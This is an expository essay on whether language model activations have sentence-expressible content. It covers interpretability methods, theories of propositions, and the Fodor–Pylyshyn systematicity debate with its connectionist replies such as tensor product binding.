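# Do language model activations have content that sentences can express?

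## What the question asks

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts which piece of text comes next. To make this prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, which researchers call activations. Researchers often describe patterns of activations in words, saying for example that one pattern stands for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. In doing so, they assume that activations have content, meaning that they represent something and can represent it rightly or wrongly, and that an English sentence can state what they represent. From the 1970s on, philosophers argued over similar assumptions about minds and about much smaller networks. Experimenters can now test some of those arguments on language models, where they can inspect every number.

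Most examples in this report use the same short text: "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) used it in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* to illustrate a method for recovering statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) from a model's activations.

### From text to activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word and each full stop counts as one token, the text about Greg and Laura has ten. The model converts each token to a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, the main test model in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers. Ten tokens therefore produce about a million numbers, counting only one vector per token per layer.

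In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that reach layer $\ell$. The attention module (Attn) moves information between token positions, so the vector at "nurse" can take in information from "Greg". The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside the layer, then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector after any layer therefore equals the token's initial vector plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. From here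 on, "activation" means the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. Most of the activations discussed below are values of the residual stream at a particular layer.

In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The vector at "Greg" can hold nothing about Greg's job, because "nurse" comes later in the text. Anything the model computes about who does which job must be in later vectors, or in a relation between vectors at several positions. So "the activations after that text" might mean the single vector at the last full stop or the whole set of vectors, and a claim may be true of the set but not of the single vector.

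Activations also differ from weights, which are the numbers that fix how each layer transforms its input. Training sets the weights, and they then stay the same from one text to the next, whereas the model computes its activations afresh each time. A model can store the fact that Paris is the capital of France in its weights. But it can get the fact that this particular Greg is a nurse only from the text, so that fact has to show up in activations. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) relates this difference to an older distinction between dispositional and occurrent states. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, while a judgement someone is making right now is occurrent. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, weights would encode the dispositional states and activations the occurrent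 ones.

### Vehicle and content

An activation is easier to confuse with what it represents than a printed sentence is with its meaning. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" sometimes for a direction in a model's activation space and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. They recommend the philosophical terms "vehicle" and "content" to separate the two. The vehicle is the internal state that represents something and has causes and effects inside the system. The content is what that state represents, which may be an object, a property, a relation or a whole state of affairs.

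*How to Think about Mental Content*, by Egan, gives the example of an adding machine. The machine goes into one physical state, then another, and together they cause a third. Under a suitable mapping, these states correspond to the numbers *n*, *m* and *n + m*. The physical states are the vehicles and the numbers are the contents. But Egan remarks that mappings are easy to find, and with enough ingenuity one can map almost anything onto almost anything. Many philosophers therefore ask for more, in particular that a state with content should be able to misrepresent. A tree's rings correspond to its age, but they cannot misrepresent it. If activations have content in this fuller sense, something must make it an *error*, and not merely a different set of numbers, for them to represent Laura as a nurse after the text about Greg and Laura. Philosophers have long disagreed about what that could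 be.

The distinction between vehicle and content also helps in interpreting experiments. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports inserting activation patterns from one model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. The insertion measurably shifted Phi-3's output towards the original input, but the text Phi-3 wrote differed in content from the source. The researchers claim only to have transferred a vehicle, which seems right. We would expect this result if content depends partly on how the rest of the model uses the activations.

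### Two views of propositions

A declarative sentence expresses a proposition. A German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who says "Snow is white" use different sentences to express the same proposition. That proposition is what both speakers believe, and it is true or false. Its truth conditions are the ways the world would have to be for it to be true. Philosophers disagree about what propositions are, and how hard it is for a sentence to match an activation vector depends on which view is right.

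On one view, propositions have parts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions*, the proposition that Jason loves Patty consists of Jason, the loving relation and Patty, in the arrangement [j[L[p]]]. Likewise, the proposition that Greg is a nurse has a part for Greg and a part for being a nurse. Gottlob Frege took the parts to be senses, roughly ways of thinking of things, while Bertrand Russell, in his early work, took them to be the things themselves. Chalmers, like many others, calls these parts concepts.

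The rival view treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, rather than as something built from parts. Suppose that Greg and Laura are the only people there could be and that each must be either a nurse or a physicist, which leaves four possible worlds. "Greg is a nurse" is true in two of them, "Laura is a physicist" is true in two, and both are true in just one. "Greg is not a physicist and Laura is not a nurse" is true only in that same world. On the possible-worlds view, it therefore expresses the same proposition as "Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist", although the two sentences have different parts.

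That coarseness is the standard complaint against the view. Mathematical truths all hold in every possible world, so on this view they are the same proposition, and anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 thereby believes that there is no greatest natural number. Structured propositions avoid this problem. But the possible-worlds view applies even to representations that have no sentence-like parts, which is an advantage when the representations are activations.

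### A map is not a sentence

A hospital floor plan might show Greg's name on a ward and Laura's in the radiation laboratory. The plan has no subject, verb or word order, but the sentence "Greg works on the ward" correctly expresses part of what it shows.

Discussions of language models often conflate whether a representation is structured like a sentence with whether a sentence can express its content. In *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, Camp argues that maps are not structured like sentences, because they combine their elements in an importantly different way. But Camp also grants that an extremely long sentence could plausibly capture the information in any given map. We could divide the map into pixels as small as we liked and have the sentence state the colour of each. So showing that an activation isn't structured like a sentence doesn't settle whether a sentence can express its content.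 Likewise, even a perfectly accurate English description of an activation is no evidence that the activation contains anything like a subject and a predicate.

Camp also warns that the possible-worlds view does not distinguish maps from sentences, because it counts everything that can be true or false as propositional. To find out what format a representation has, one must look at how it functions in a larger system: how users get information out of it, what other representations the system can produce, and how changing one element affects the content of the whole. An experimenter can examine counterparts of all of these in a neural network.

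Chalmers is willing to include map-like states, such as a mouse's representation of places, among the things an interpreter of AI systems should log. He also allows for propositions that no sentence of our language can express, and suggests that new notation might capture them at least imperfectly.

### Three strengths of a yes

The weakest interesting claim is that an activation is *expressible in gist*, meaning that some sentence correctly describes roughly what it is about. After the model reads the text about Greg and Laura, its activations would have to represent something like people and their jobs, or more specifically a nurse and a physicist, but they would not have to represent who has which job. In Chalmers's more alarming example, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and a list of active concepts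 does not distinguish the two.

An activation is *expressible exactly* if some sentence is true in just the conditions in which the activation is accurate. This is a much stricter requirement. The activations would have to represent Greg as the nurse and Laura as the physicist, and the sentence would have to cover everything else they represent, which may be a lot. A model might also compute that Greg is probably a man, that the text looks like a logic exercise, or that a third name is likely to follow. If those are part of the content, the activations could be inaccurate even when "Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist" is true. A longer sentence could add the missing items, with numerical probabilities where needed.

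A sentence usefully expresses an activation's content only if a reader can understand it without consulting the vector. Without this requirement, the answer is trivially yes, because "Things are as this vector represents them" is true in exactly the right conditions, though uninformative. With it, the main obstacle may be vocabulary rather than length, so adding more words, as in Camp's pixel-by-pixel sentence, may not be enough. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and they deliberately allow for concepts that have no natural human description. If models rely on many of these, even a very long sentence in present-day English might not express an activation's content exactly.

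Exactness as defined here concerns only truth conditions, so the two sentences about Greg and Laura would be just as exact in reverse order. A *sentence-structured* state also needs parts or dimensions that correspond to the parts of the sentence and combine as they do. The activations would have to contain something for Greg, something for being a nurse, and something that joins them. The component for "nurse" should reappear when the text makes Laura the nurse, and replacing it with the component for "physicist" in the state about Greg should produce a state that represents Greg as a physicist. The components could be directions that overlap across all 3,584 numbers in the list rather than separate stretches of it. Philosophers who think that thought requires this sort of structure often appeal to systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that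 Mary loves John.

Having sentence structure is different from being exactly expressible in sentences. The floor plan might be exactly expressible even though it has no sentence structure. A vector might have distinct components for Greg and for nurse but also carry other content that no sentence captures.

### Content without belief

Even if the activations represent that Greg is a nurse, it does not follow that the model believes it. Belief is one of many propositional attitudes, which are relations between a thinker and a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* gives the example of Elvis being dead, which one can believe, desire, fear or regret. On the standard representational theory, these attitudes are different relations to the same mental representation. Similarly, "Suppose that Greg is a nurse" and "In the novel, Greg is a nurse" might both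 lead a model to represent the proposition without treating it as a fact.

Philosophers disagree about what would make such a state a belief. Williams and colleagues report an argument by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that the state must at least drive behaviour that suits its content, not merely carry the information. Levinstein and Herrmann later proposed four criteria that a representation can meet to varying degrees. Chalmers avoids part of the dispute by using a broader notion of attitude that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. One can therefore accept that an activation has content, and even that a sentence expresses it exactly, while denying that language models believe anything.

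### What would count as evidence

The evidence for expressibility in gist comes from what causes a state and what the state does. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one property off activations. If a probe for "nurse" works on new texts, including texts that paraphrase the word, the activations carry information about nursing. Such correlations are easy to find, so the other half of the test is to alter the activation along the direction the probe picked out and check whether the model starts to treat Greg as a physicist. If the output doesn't change, the probe may have found information that the model never uses, and the case for content is weaker. A failed probe is less informative, because the information could be at another layer or in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

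Exactness is harder to establish, because the sentence must leave nothing out. One test is to look for differences between activations that affect what the model does but that the description misses. Suppose the best available description is "Greg is a nurse" both for that text and for "Greg is a nurse on the night shift". If the activations differ, and the difference later affects what the model writes about Greg's working hours, the description was incomplete. Another test is to rebuild the activation from its description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild it from those words alone, and they score the pair on how close the copy is to the original. Anthropic, the company where they work, reports that the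 descriptions also became more informative as the score improved.

A good copy is evidence but not proof, because the wording could serve as a private code between the two models, allowing an accurate copy even from false sentences. A poor copy is also ambiguous, since some of the lost numbers may have had no content, like the thickness of the ink in a printed word. The strongest evidence against exactness would be a difference that the model demonstrably uses but that nobody can put into words, even by coining new ones.

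The most informative tests for sentence structure are swaps. An experimenter would try to exchange whatever links Greg to "nurse" and Laura to "physicist", without changing how the model represents the names or the jobs, and see whether its answers about the two people switch. Another test is whether the model uses the same component for "nurse" with Greg, Laura and people who weren't in its training data. It would count against structure if the states for "Laura is a nurse" and "Greg is a nurse" had nothing in common, or if replacing the name regularly scrambled the job. A probe that outputs the correct sentence is not much evidence either way, because a person can also read "Greg works on the ward" off a floor plan, which has no sentence structure.

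## The argument that thought needs sentence-like symbols, 1975 to 1988

The idea that thoughts are built like sentences dates back at least to the fourteenth century, when William of Ockham described a mental language with its own grammar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the idea played little part in theories of the mind from the early modern period until 1975, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived it in his book *The Language of Thought*.

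Fodor started from the psychology of his day, which explained choice as comparing options and concept learning as testing hypotheses. He argued that a mind can do neither without a medium in which to represent the options and hypotheses. He concluded that the mind has such a medium, an inner system of symbols often called Mentalese. It can't be English, since infants and animals also choose and learn.

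In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor made the claim more exact by holding that the mental state itself, and not only the proposition it represents, has parts. The language of thought is therefore a hypothesis about vehicles, the representations that carry content. Porot and Mandelbaum still introduce it as a thesis about the structure of mental representations in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (2025).

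### Two machines that make the same inference

By the late 1980s the main rival was connectionism, which tried to explain the mind with networks of simple units. Each unit adds up the activity that reaches it over weighted connections and passes on a result, and the network learns by changing the weights. Language models are much larger descendants of these networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that connectionist networks represent things but objected that the representations had no parts.

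A system is "classical", in their sense, if it meets two conditions. Its complex representations must contain simpler ones, with the meaning of the whole depending on the meanings of the parts and how they fit together. Its processes must also respond to this structure, so that a single rule can apply to every representation of a given form.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) compare two simple machines. The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" that excites a node labelled "A". (A node may be one unit or a pattern over many.) Both machines infer A from A&B. But on the tape, the symbol "A" is physically part of the symbol "A&B", whereas in the network one node causes activity in another.

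The labels can obscure this, because the label "A&B" has parts but the node that bears it does not. Relabelling the nodes would not change how the network runs, whereas changing the symbols on the tape would change what the classical machine does. Similarly, when someone attaches an English phrase to a unit in a language model, the grammar of the phrase may be nowhere in the model.

Spreading a representation over many units does not by itself give it constituents. A connectionist might represent a cup as a pattern over many small features, such as having a handle. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this gives something like a definition of "cup". The phrase "has a handle" is no more a part of the symbol for a cup than "unmarried man" is a part of the word "bachelor". By contrast, "Mary" is a part of "John loves Mary", and nobody can write the sentence without writing the name. To capture this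 difference, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin added the condition in 1990 that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if the first occurs whenever the second does (quoted in Aydede, *Language of Thought*, 1997).

### John loves Mary

Suppose a network represents the thought that John loves Mary by switching on three nodes, one for John, one for loving and one for Mary. The thought that Mary loves John would switch on the same three nodes, so the network's state doesn't determine who loves whom. A sentence can express only the gist of such a state.

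An obvious repair is to build the roles into the nodes, with one node for John as the lover and another for John as the beloved. Fodor and Pylyshyn show that this works for one clause and fails for two. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally becomes the set

$$\{\text{John-agent},\ \text{loves},\ \text{Mary-patient},\ \text{Bill-agent},\ \text{hates},\ \text{Sally-patient}\}$$

and so does the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Nothing in the set settles whether Mary is on the receiving end of the loving or the hating.

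We could make the nodes more specific still, with one for the agent who loves Mary, another for the agent who hates Sally, and so on. The network would then need about as many basic nodes as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Even this network would represent "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" and "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary" in the same way.

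The nodes could have an internal grammar, with a reusable part for John and another for the agent role, but the network would then have constituents.

### Four reasons to want parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn give four arguments that human thought has constituents, and they admit that these come to much the same thing.

People have finite brains but can apparently think indefinitely many thoughts, a capacity called productivity. This is possible if complex representations are built from simpler ones by rules that can apply again to their own results, as in "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland objected that people soon get lost in nested sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed the difficulty to limited memory, since other kinds of nesting are easy to follow. They added that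 one can lengthen a computer's tape without changing the machine, whereas giving a network more memory means adding units, which makes it a different network. That point applies less well to transformers, which read a longer text with the same weights and compute more vectors, up to some maximum length. Still, Fodor and Pylyshyn did not want to rely on productivity, because their opponents could refuse to set aside the limits of real minds.

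Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument, from systematicity, needs no such idealisation. A tourist with a phrase book might learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn claim that thought works the same way, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They were willing to bet that this is true of most animals too, so that an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

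Constituents would explain this systematicity. If the two thoughts have the same parts, anyone equipped to think one is equipped to think the other. If each thought is a single node, a network could easily have one without the other. A connectionist could decide to build only networks that have both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that a theory must explain what mechanism ensures systematicity, not just stipulate it. Today an obvious candidate is training on text in which the same names appear in many roles, though this leaves open whether such training works by producing constituents.

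Compositionality requires that a part mean roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. Knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand the idiom "kicked the bucket". The connectionist Paul Smolensky had suggested that a network would represent coffee differently depending on whether it was in a can, a tree or a man, and that these representations would share only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer with an inference: turtles are slower than rabbits, rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" stands for a slightly different relation in each premise, it is hard to see why the conclusion follows. This is a good objection to a theory on which nothing stays constant, but it doesn't rule out a representation of coffee that has a stable component and also varies with context.

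*Coherence of inference.* People who infer P from "P and Q" also infer P from "P and Q and R". A classical system can make both inferences with one rule. A network with a separate node for each premise needs a separate connection for each inference, and it could have one connection without the other. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, such a network might simplify only premises it acquired on Tuesdays.

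### The dilemma

These arguments leave connectionists with two options. They can build networks whose states have constituents and whose processes respond to those constituents. Fodor and Pylyshyn would then say that such a network *implements* a classical system, as circuits implement a program, and so contributes nothing new to the theory of thought. Connectionists can instead do without constituents, but then their theory makes it an accident that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

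Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to connectionism as a theory of how symbol processing is implemented. A VAX, a popular computer of the time, is also a network of elements that excite one another and change state at a threshold, but it is a conventional computer at the level of the symbols it processes.

The first option proved more contentious. Aydede notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn hardly discuss it, apparently because they took it to be true by definition. Under their 1988 conditions, a network is classical if it has combinatorial structure and structure-sensitive processes, however it achieves them, while the 1990 condition counts it as classical only if a representation's parts are present whenever the whole is. By then, Smolensky and others were proposing vector representations, called tensor products, that seemed to have combinatorial structure without separately present parts. Aydede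 argues that the 1988 conditions are what matter, so any such network that worked would be a new kind of language of thought rather than an alternative to one.

I think that reading is better, but it also makes the first option much less embarrassing for connectionists. If a network performed structure-sensitive inference without separate symbols, that would be an important discovery about how thought can work, even if the network counted as an implementation.

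### What the argument says about expressibility

If the argument succeeds, it shows that human thoughts are structured like sentences. It does not bear on whether sentences can express a state's content in gist or exactly. Like the floor plan, the node for A&B has no sentence structure, but the sentence "A and B" states exactly what the node represents. Fodor and Pylyshyn say in a footnote that a representation need not be complex just because its content is. Both sides can agree that the thought that P is part of the thought that P and Q, and still disagree about whether the mental representation has any parts.

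Both sides mostly assumed that English could express what the nodes represented, since they labelled the nodes in English. The exception was the small features that a network learns for itself. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that these need not correspond to English words and may be finer-grained than any word we have. Smolensky went further, holding that exact laws of thought could be stated only in terms of such features and that ordinary concepts gave an approximation. If that is right, English might describe a network's states only approximately. But this doesn't affect the dispute about constituents, because a classical system could also have basic symbols that no English word translates.

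### Is thought really systematic?

Most participants in the debate treated systematicity as obvious, but Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, denies that language is systematic, at least if that means that words of the same kind can always replace one another. "Put" and "stow" are both transitive verbs, but we can say "John stowed his gear" and not "John put his gear". Similarly, we can say "Alice showed Martha the book" but not "Alice described Martha the book". Dividing words into ever finer kinds would remove the exceptions, but it would also make the claim that language is systematic trivial, because any set of sentences is systematic under some classification.

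Johnson thinks the case for systematic thought is no better, since it rests largely on intuition and an analogy with language. For example, he can picture a small black box inside a large glass sphere, but doubts that he can picture the large sphere inside the small box.

The grammatical examples weaken the general principle more than they weaken Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Someone who can't say "Alice described Martha the book" can still think that Alice described the book to Martha, and Johnson's list includes no case of a person who understands "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". The examples do show that defenders must explain which thoughts go together, and that they can't do so by pointing to grammar. McLaughlin defended the premise again in *Systematicity redux* (2009).

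### Do symbols explain it?

A classical system can also fail to be systematic. Its grammar might allow the symbol for John to appear only as the subject of "loves" and the symbol for Mary only as the object. The system would still have constituents and structure-sensitive rules, but it could represent that John loves Mary and not that Mary loves John. To rule this out, a classicist must also assume that the grammar treats the two names alike, just as a connectionist must assume something about how the network is wired or trained.

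Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, concludes that neither theory explains systematicity, because both rely on arbitrary extra hypotheses. The cognitive scientist Robert Hadley had also noticed that both theories need extra hypotheses, but he concluded that both explain systematicity, because each makes it necessary once suitable hypotheses are added. Aizawa replies that a theory can entail a fact without explaining it, if someone chose the extra hypothesis just to get that result.

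The classicist's best answer is probably that classicism explains systematicity better than its rivals do. *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* treats the arguments as inferences to the best explanation, where the better explanation is simpler and less ad hoc. One general rule for names is simpler than a long list of paired nodes. This gives classicism an advantage over the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, but not over a network that learns to reuse its representations of John and Mary. To find out what such a network reuses, one has to look inside it, as later experiments on binding in language models try to do.

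### The hypothesis in 2022

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, revived the hypothesis on different grounds. They survey experiments on perception, infants, animals and social judgement, along with computational models of learning, and argue that a language-like format recurs across them, rather than arguing mainly from systematicity. They characterise this format by six properties: discrete constituents, role-filler independence, predicate–argument structure, logical operators, availability for many kinds of inference, and abstract content. Role-filler independence, which the role-specific nodes lacked, means that the symbol for John stays the same whether John is the lover or the beloved. The six properties form a cluster, so a format can be more or less language-like, and a mind can use other formats alongside a language-like one.

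That is easier to defend than the 1988 position, and easier to test piece by piece. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that three of the six properties (discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators) lead to predictions that fit actual human cognition poorly. Lupyan thinks the hypothesis describes how human thought ought to work rather than how it does. The psychologist Joshua Hartshorne and co-authors are more sympathetic to the hypothesis. They agree that language-like representations are part of the best account, but think we can't understand them without the other parts, including what neural networks have taught us.

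In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers separates two claims that Fodor combined. The representational claim, which Chalmers traces to Ockham, is roughly that thoughts have structured representations. The computational claim, which is Fodor's own, is roughly that thinking consists of operations on symbols. Chalmers rejects only the computational claim, and reads the 2022 article as defending only the representational one. If the two claims are separate, a language model's states could be structured like sentences even though all its computation is arithmetic on vectors.

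## The connectionist reply: structure without separate parts, 1986 to 1997

Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma is easiest to see in networks that give each thing or each fact its own node. By 1988 many connectionists preferred distributed representations, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrast with local ones in *Distributed Representations*. A local representation uses one unit for each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many entities.

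The main attraction was generalisation. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the connections leading out of the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of the same units are active for "gorilla", so the change also makes the network more likely to output that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the connections from the units all apes share weaken, while the units that distinguish chimpanzees stay connected to liking onions. A network with one unit per species needs an extra mechanism to generalise in this way.

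A network can't easily represent "chimpanzee" and "onion" at once if they are alternative distributed patterns over the same units. Hinton and colleagues therefore represented each role locally, by its own group of units, with one group for the agent of the liking and another for its patient, the thing liked. Within each group, the representation is still distributed. This distinguishes chimpanzees liking onions from onions liking chimpanzees, but the designer must decide in advance how many roles there are. What the network learns about chimpanzees as agents also doesn't automatically carry over to chimpanzees as patients, because different units are involved.

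Hinton and colleagues described distributed representations as one way to implement symbolic theories rather than an alternative to them. But they added that the symbolic description might capture only the coarse features of what the network does.

### How much a description in words leaves out

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) made that qualification the central claim of a theory. It distinguishes the conceptual level, where we describe a system using the concepts people consciously use for the task, from the subconceptual level of units and connections. When people consciously follow a rule, a conceptual description can be reasonably precise. But most skilled thought, including fluent speech, is intuitive, and Smolensky expected no conceptual description of it to be complete, formal and precise all at once. He expected such descriptions to be good approximations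 under the right conditions, as classical mechanics is to quantum mechanics.

As an example, Smolensky describes a small network he built with a colleague. It answers questions about an electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance goes up. Its many connections each favour combinations of current, voltage and resistance that fit Ohm's law, but no part of the network contains a statement of the law. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always answers correctly, as if it had the law written inside it. Given contradictory information, it satisfies as many constraints as it can, and may violate Ohm's law. The description "the network follows Ohm's law" is therefore useful, but true only under ideal conditions. The researchers built in the network's expertise by hand, so it illustrates the claim but is not evidence that trained networks work the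 same way. Smolensky acknowledged this, and expected a proper empirical assessment to be at least a decade away.

The coffee example, which Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked, applies the same idea to single concepts. Pylyshyn had suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee. Smolensky imagines units for features such as hot liquid, burnt odour, upright container with a handle, and brown liquid touching porcelain. The subtraction removes the container but leaves the brown liquid touching porcelain, so the result represents coffee as it is in a cup. Starting from a can with coffee would leave a different but overlapping pattern, and Smolensky holds that the network treats the two alike because they overlap. Context therefore changes the network's pattern for coffee itself, whereas the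 context of the word "coffee" in a sentence consists of the words around it.

None of this shows that sentences can't express a network's states exactly. Smolensky's claim is mainly about the laws by which states change, and about descriptions in everyday concepts. The features in the models of the time often had English descriptions, though awkward ones. A network that learned the past tense of English verbs had a feature for "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". A long list of such phrases might state the content of a pattern exactly, even if the word "went" did so only roughly. Networks that learn their own features are a harder case, and Smolensky admitted that nobody had a general answer to what those features represent.

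### Binding by multiplication

The coffee example did not explain how a network could represent who loves whom. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems* (Smolensky, 1990) gave a method, which began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. We describe a structure as a set of roles, such as agent and patient, each with a filler, such as John or Mary. We give each role and each filler a vector. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The resulting table of numbers is their tensor product, written ⊗. To represent the whole structure, we add the tables.

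Take vectors of two numbers:

$$\text{John}=(1,0),\quad \text{Mary}=(0,1),\quad \text{agent}=(1,0),\quad \text{patient}=(0,1)$$

If we just add the names, we get (1,1) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". The tensor products keep the two apart. "John loves Mary" becomes

$$\text{John}\otimes\text{agent}+\text{Mary}\otimes\text{patient}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

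and "Mary loves John" becomes

$$\text{Mary}\otimes\text{agent}+\text{John}\otimes\text{patient}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A network can hold each table as the activity of four units. To find out who the agent is, we multiply the table by the agent vector (1,0). The first table gives (1,0), which is John, and the second gives (0,1), which is Mary. (The verb would need a role and a filler of its own, and so longer vectors.)

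So far this does little more than the separate groups of units in the 1986 design. Because the agent vector is (1,0) and the patient vector is (0,1), the left column of each table is simply a copy of the agent's name and the right column a copy of the patient's. The method becomes more interesting when the roles are distributed too, so that their vectors overlap. Suppose patient = (0.6, 0.8). Then "John loves Mary" becomes

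$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying by the agent vector gives (1, 0.6), which is John plus 0.6 of Mary. The 0.6 measures how far the two roles overlap. In general, when we use a role's own vector $r_i$ to read its filler, the filler of another role $r_j$ intrudes with weight

$$\frac{r_j\cdot r_i}{r_i\cdot r_i}$$

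relative to the correct one. The more alike two roles are, the worse the confusion.

But the table has not lost any information. If we multiply it by (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0), we get (1, 0), which is exactly John. That vector works because its product with the agent vector is 1 and with the patient vector is 0. Smolensky proves that every role has such a reading vector as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The stray 0.6 of Mary came from reading the table with the wrong vector, and the table still determines who loves whom. An experimenter who reads a network in slightly the wrong direction could make the same mistake and conclude that its representation is muddled.

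If each role vector has only two numbers, at most two roles can be independent, so adding a third would make some interference unavoidable. Smolensky saw an advantage in this. A network with a separate group of units for each role can't represent more roles than it has groups, but a network that uses tensor products can keep adding bindings as its accuracy gradually declines.

The method also gives a more exact version of the coffee example. With the overlapping roles, John as agent has the table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and John as patient has the table with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0). The patterns differ with the context, but we can calculate how similar they are. Both use the same vector for John, which provides the constancy that Fodor and Pylyshyn said an inference needs.

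Their two-clause problem is harder to solve. If we add the bindings for "John loves Mary" to those for "Bill hates Sally", using only the roles agent and patient, we can't tell from the sum who is paired with whom. Smolensky describes the same failure with pairs of letters. If we code letters by position and add the patterns for *ab* and *cd*, we get the same sum as for *ad* and *cb*. One remedy is to use more specific roles, such as "comes before *b*". Another is to treat a whole clause as a filler and bind it to a role in a larger structure. This allows nesting, but the tables grow quickly. If each name has 100 numbers and each role has 10, a name inside three levels of structure needs 100 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 100,000 numbers.

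### Wholes that do not contain their parts

In these tables the names appear in the columns. But with the overlapping roles, the columns are (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), and neither is the vector for John. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1990 that such representations can still be compositional. A written sentence has *concatenative* compositionality because it contains its words. A representation has *functional* compositionality if one general and reliable procedure builds it from its parts and another recovers them, even if the representation doesn't contain those parts.

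For example, let John be 1 and Mary be 3, and let the code for a sentence be 2 to the power of the agent's number times 3 to the power of the patient's. "John loves Mary" is then 2¹ × 3³ = 54, and "Mary loves John" is 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Neither 54 nor 24 has a 1 or a 3 written in it, but anyone can factorise them to find out who loves whom. According to van Gelder, classical theories require concatenation, so a network with merely functional compositionality would have structured representations without implementing a language of thought.

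Smolensky designed a code of this kind, and the computer scientist Jordan Pollack trained networks to learn one. Pollack's network compresses the vectors for several parts into a single vector the same length as each part, and a second set of connections learns to expand it again. Because the lengths match, the network can use the result as a part in the next step. It might compress "loves" and "Mary" into one vector, then compress that vector with "John". The codes stay the same length however deep the nesting goes, but errors build up as the structures get larger.

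In 1990 Chalmers showed that a network could transform a sentence encoded this way without first recovering its words. He used Pollack's method to encode simple active sentences and their passive versions, then trained another network to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for the passive one. It also succeeded on sentences outside its training examples. A classicist could otherwise suspect that the code is only a storage format, and that the network has to decode the sentence, apply a classical rule to the words, and encode the result.

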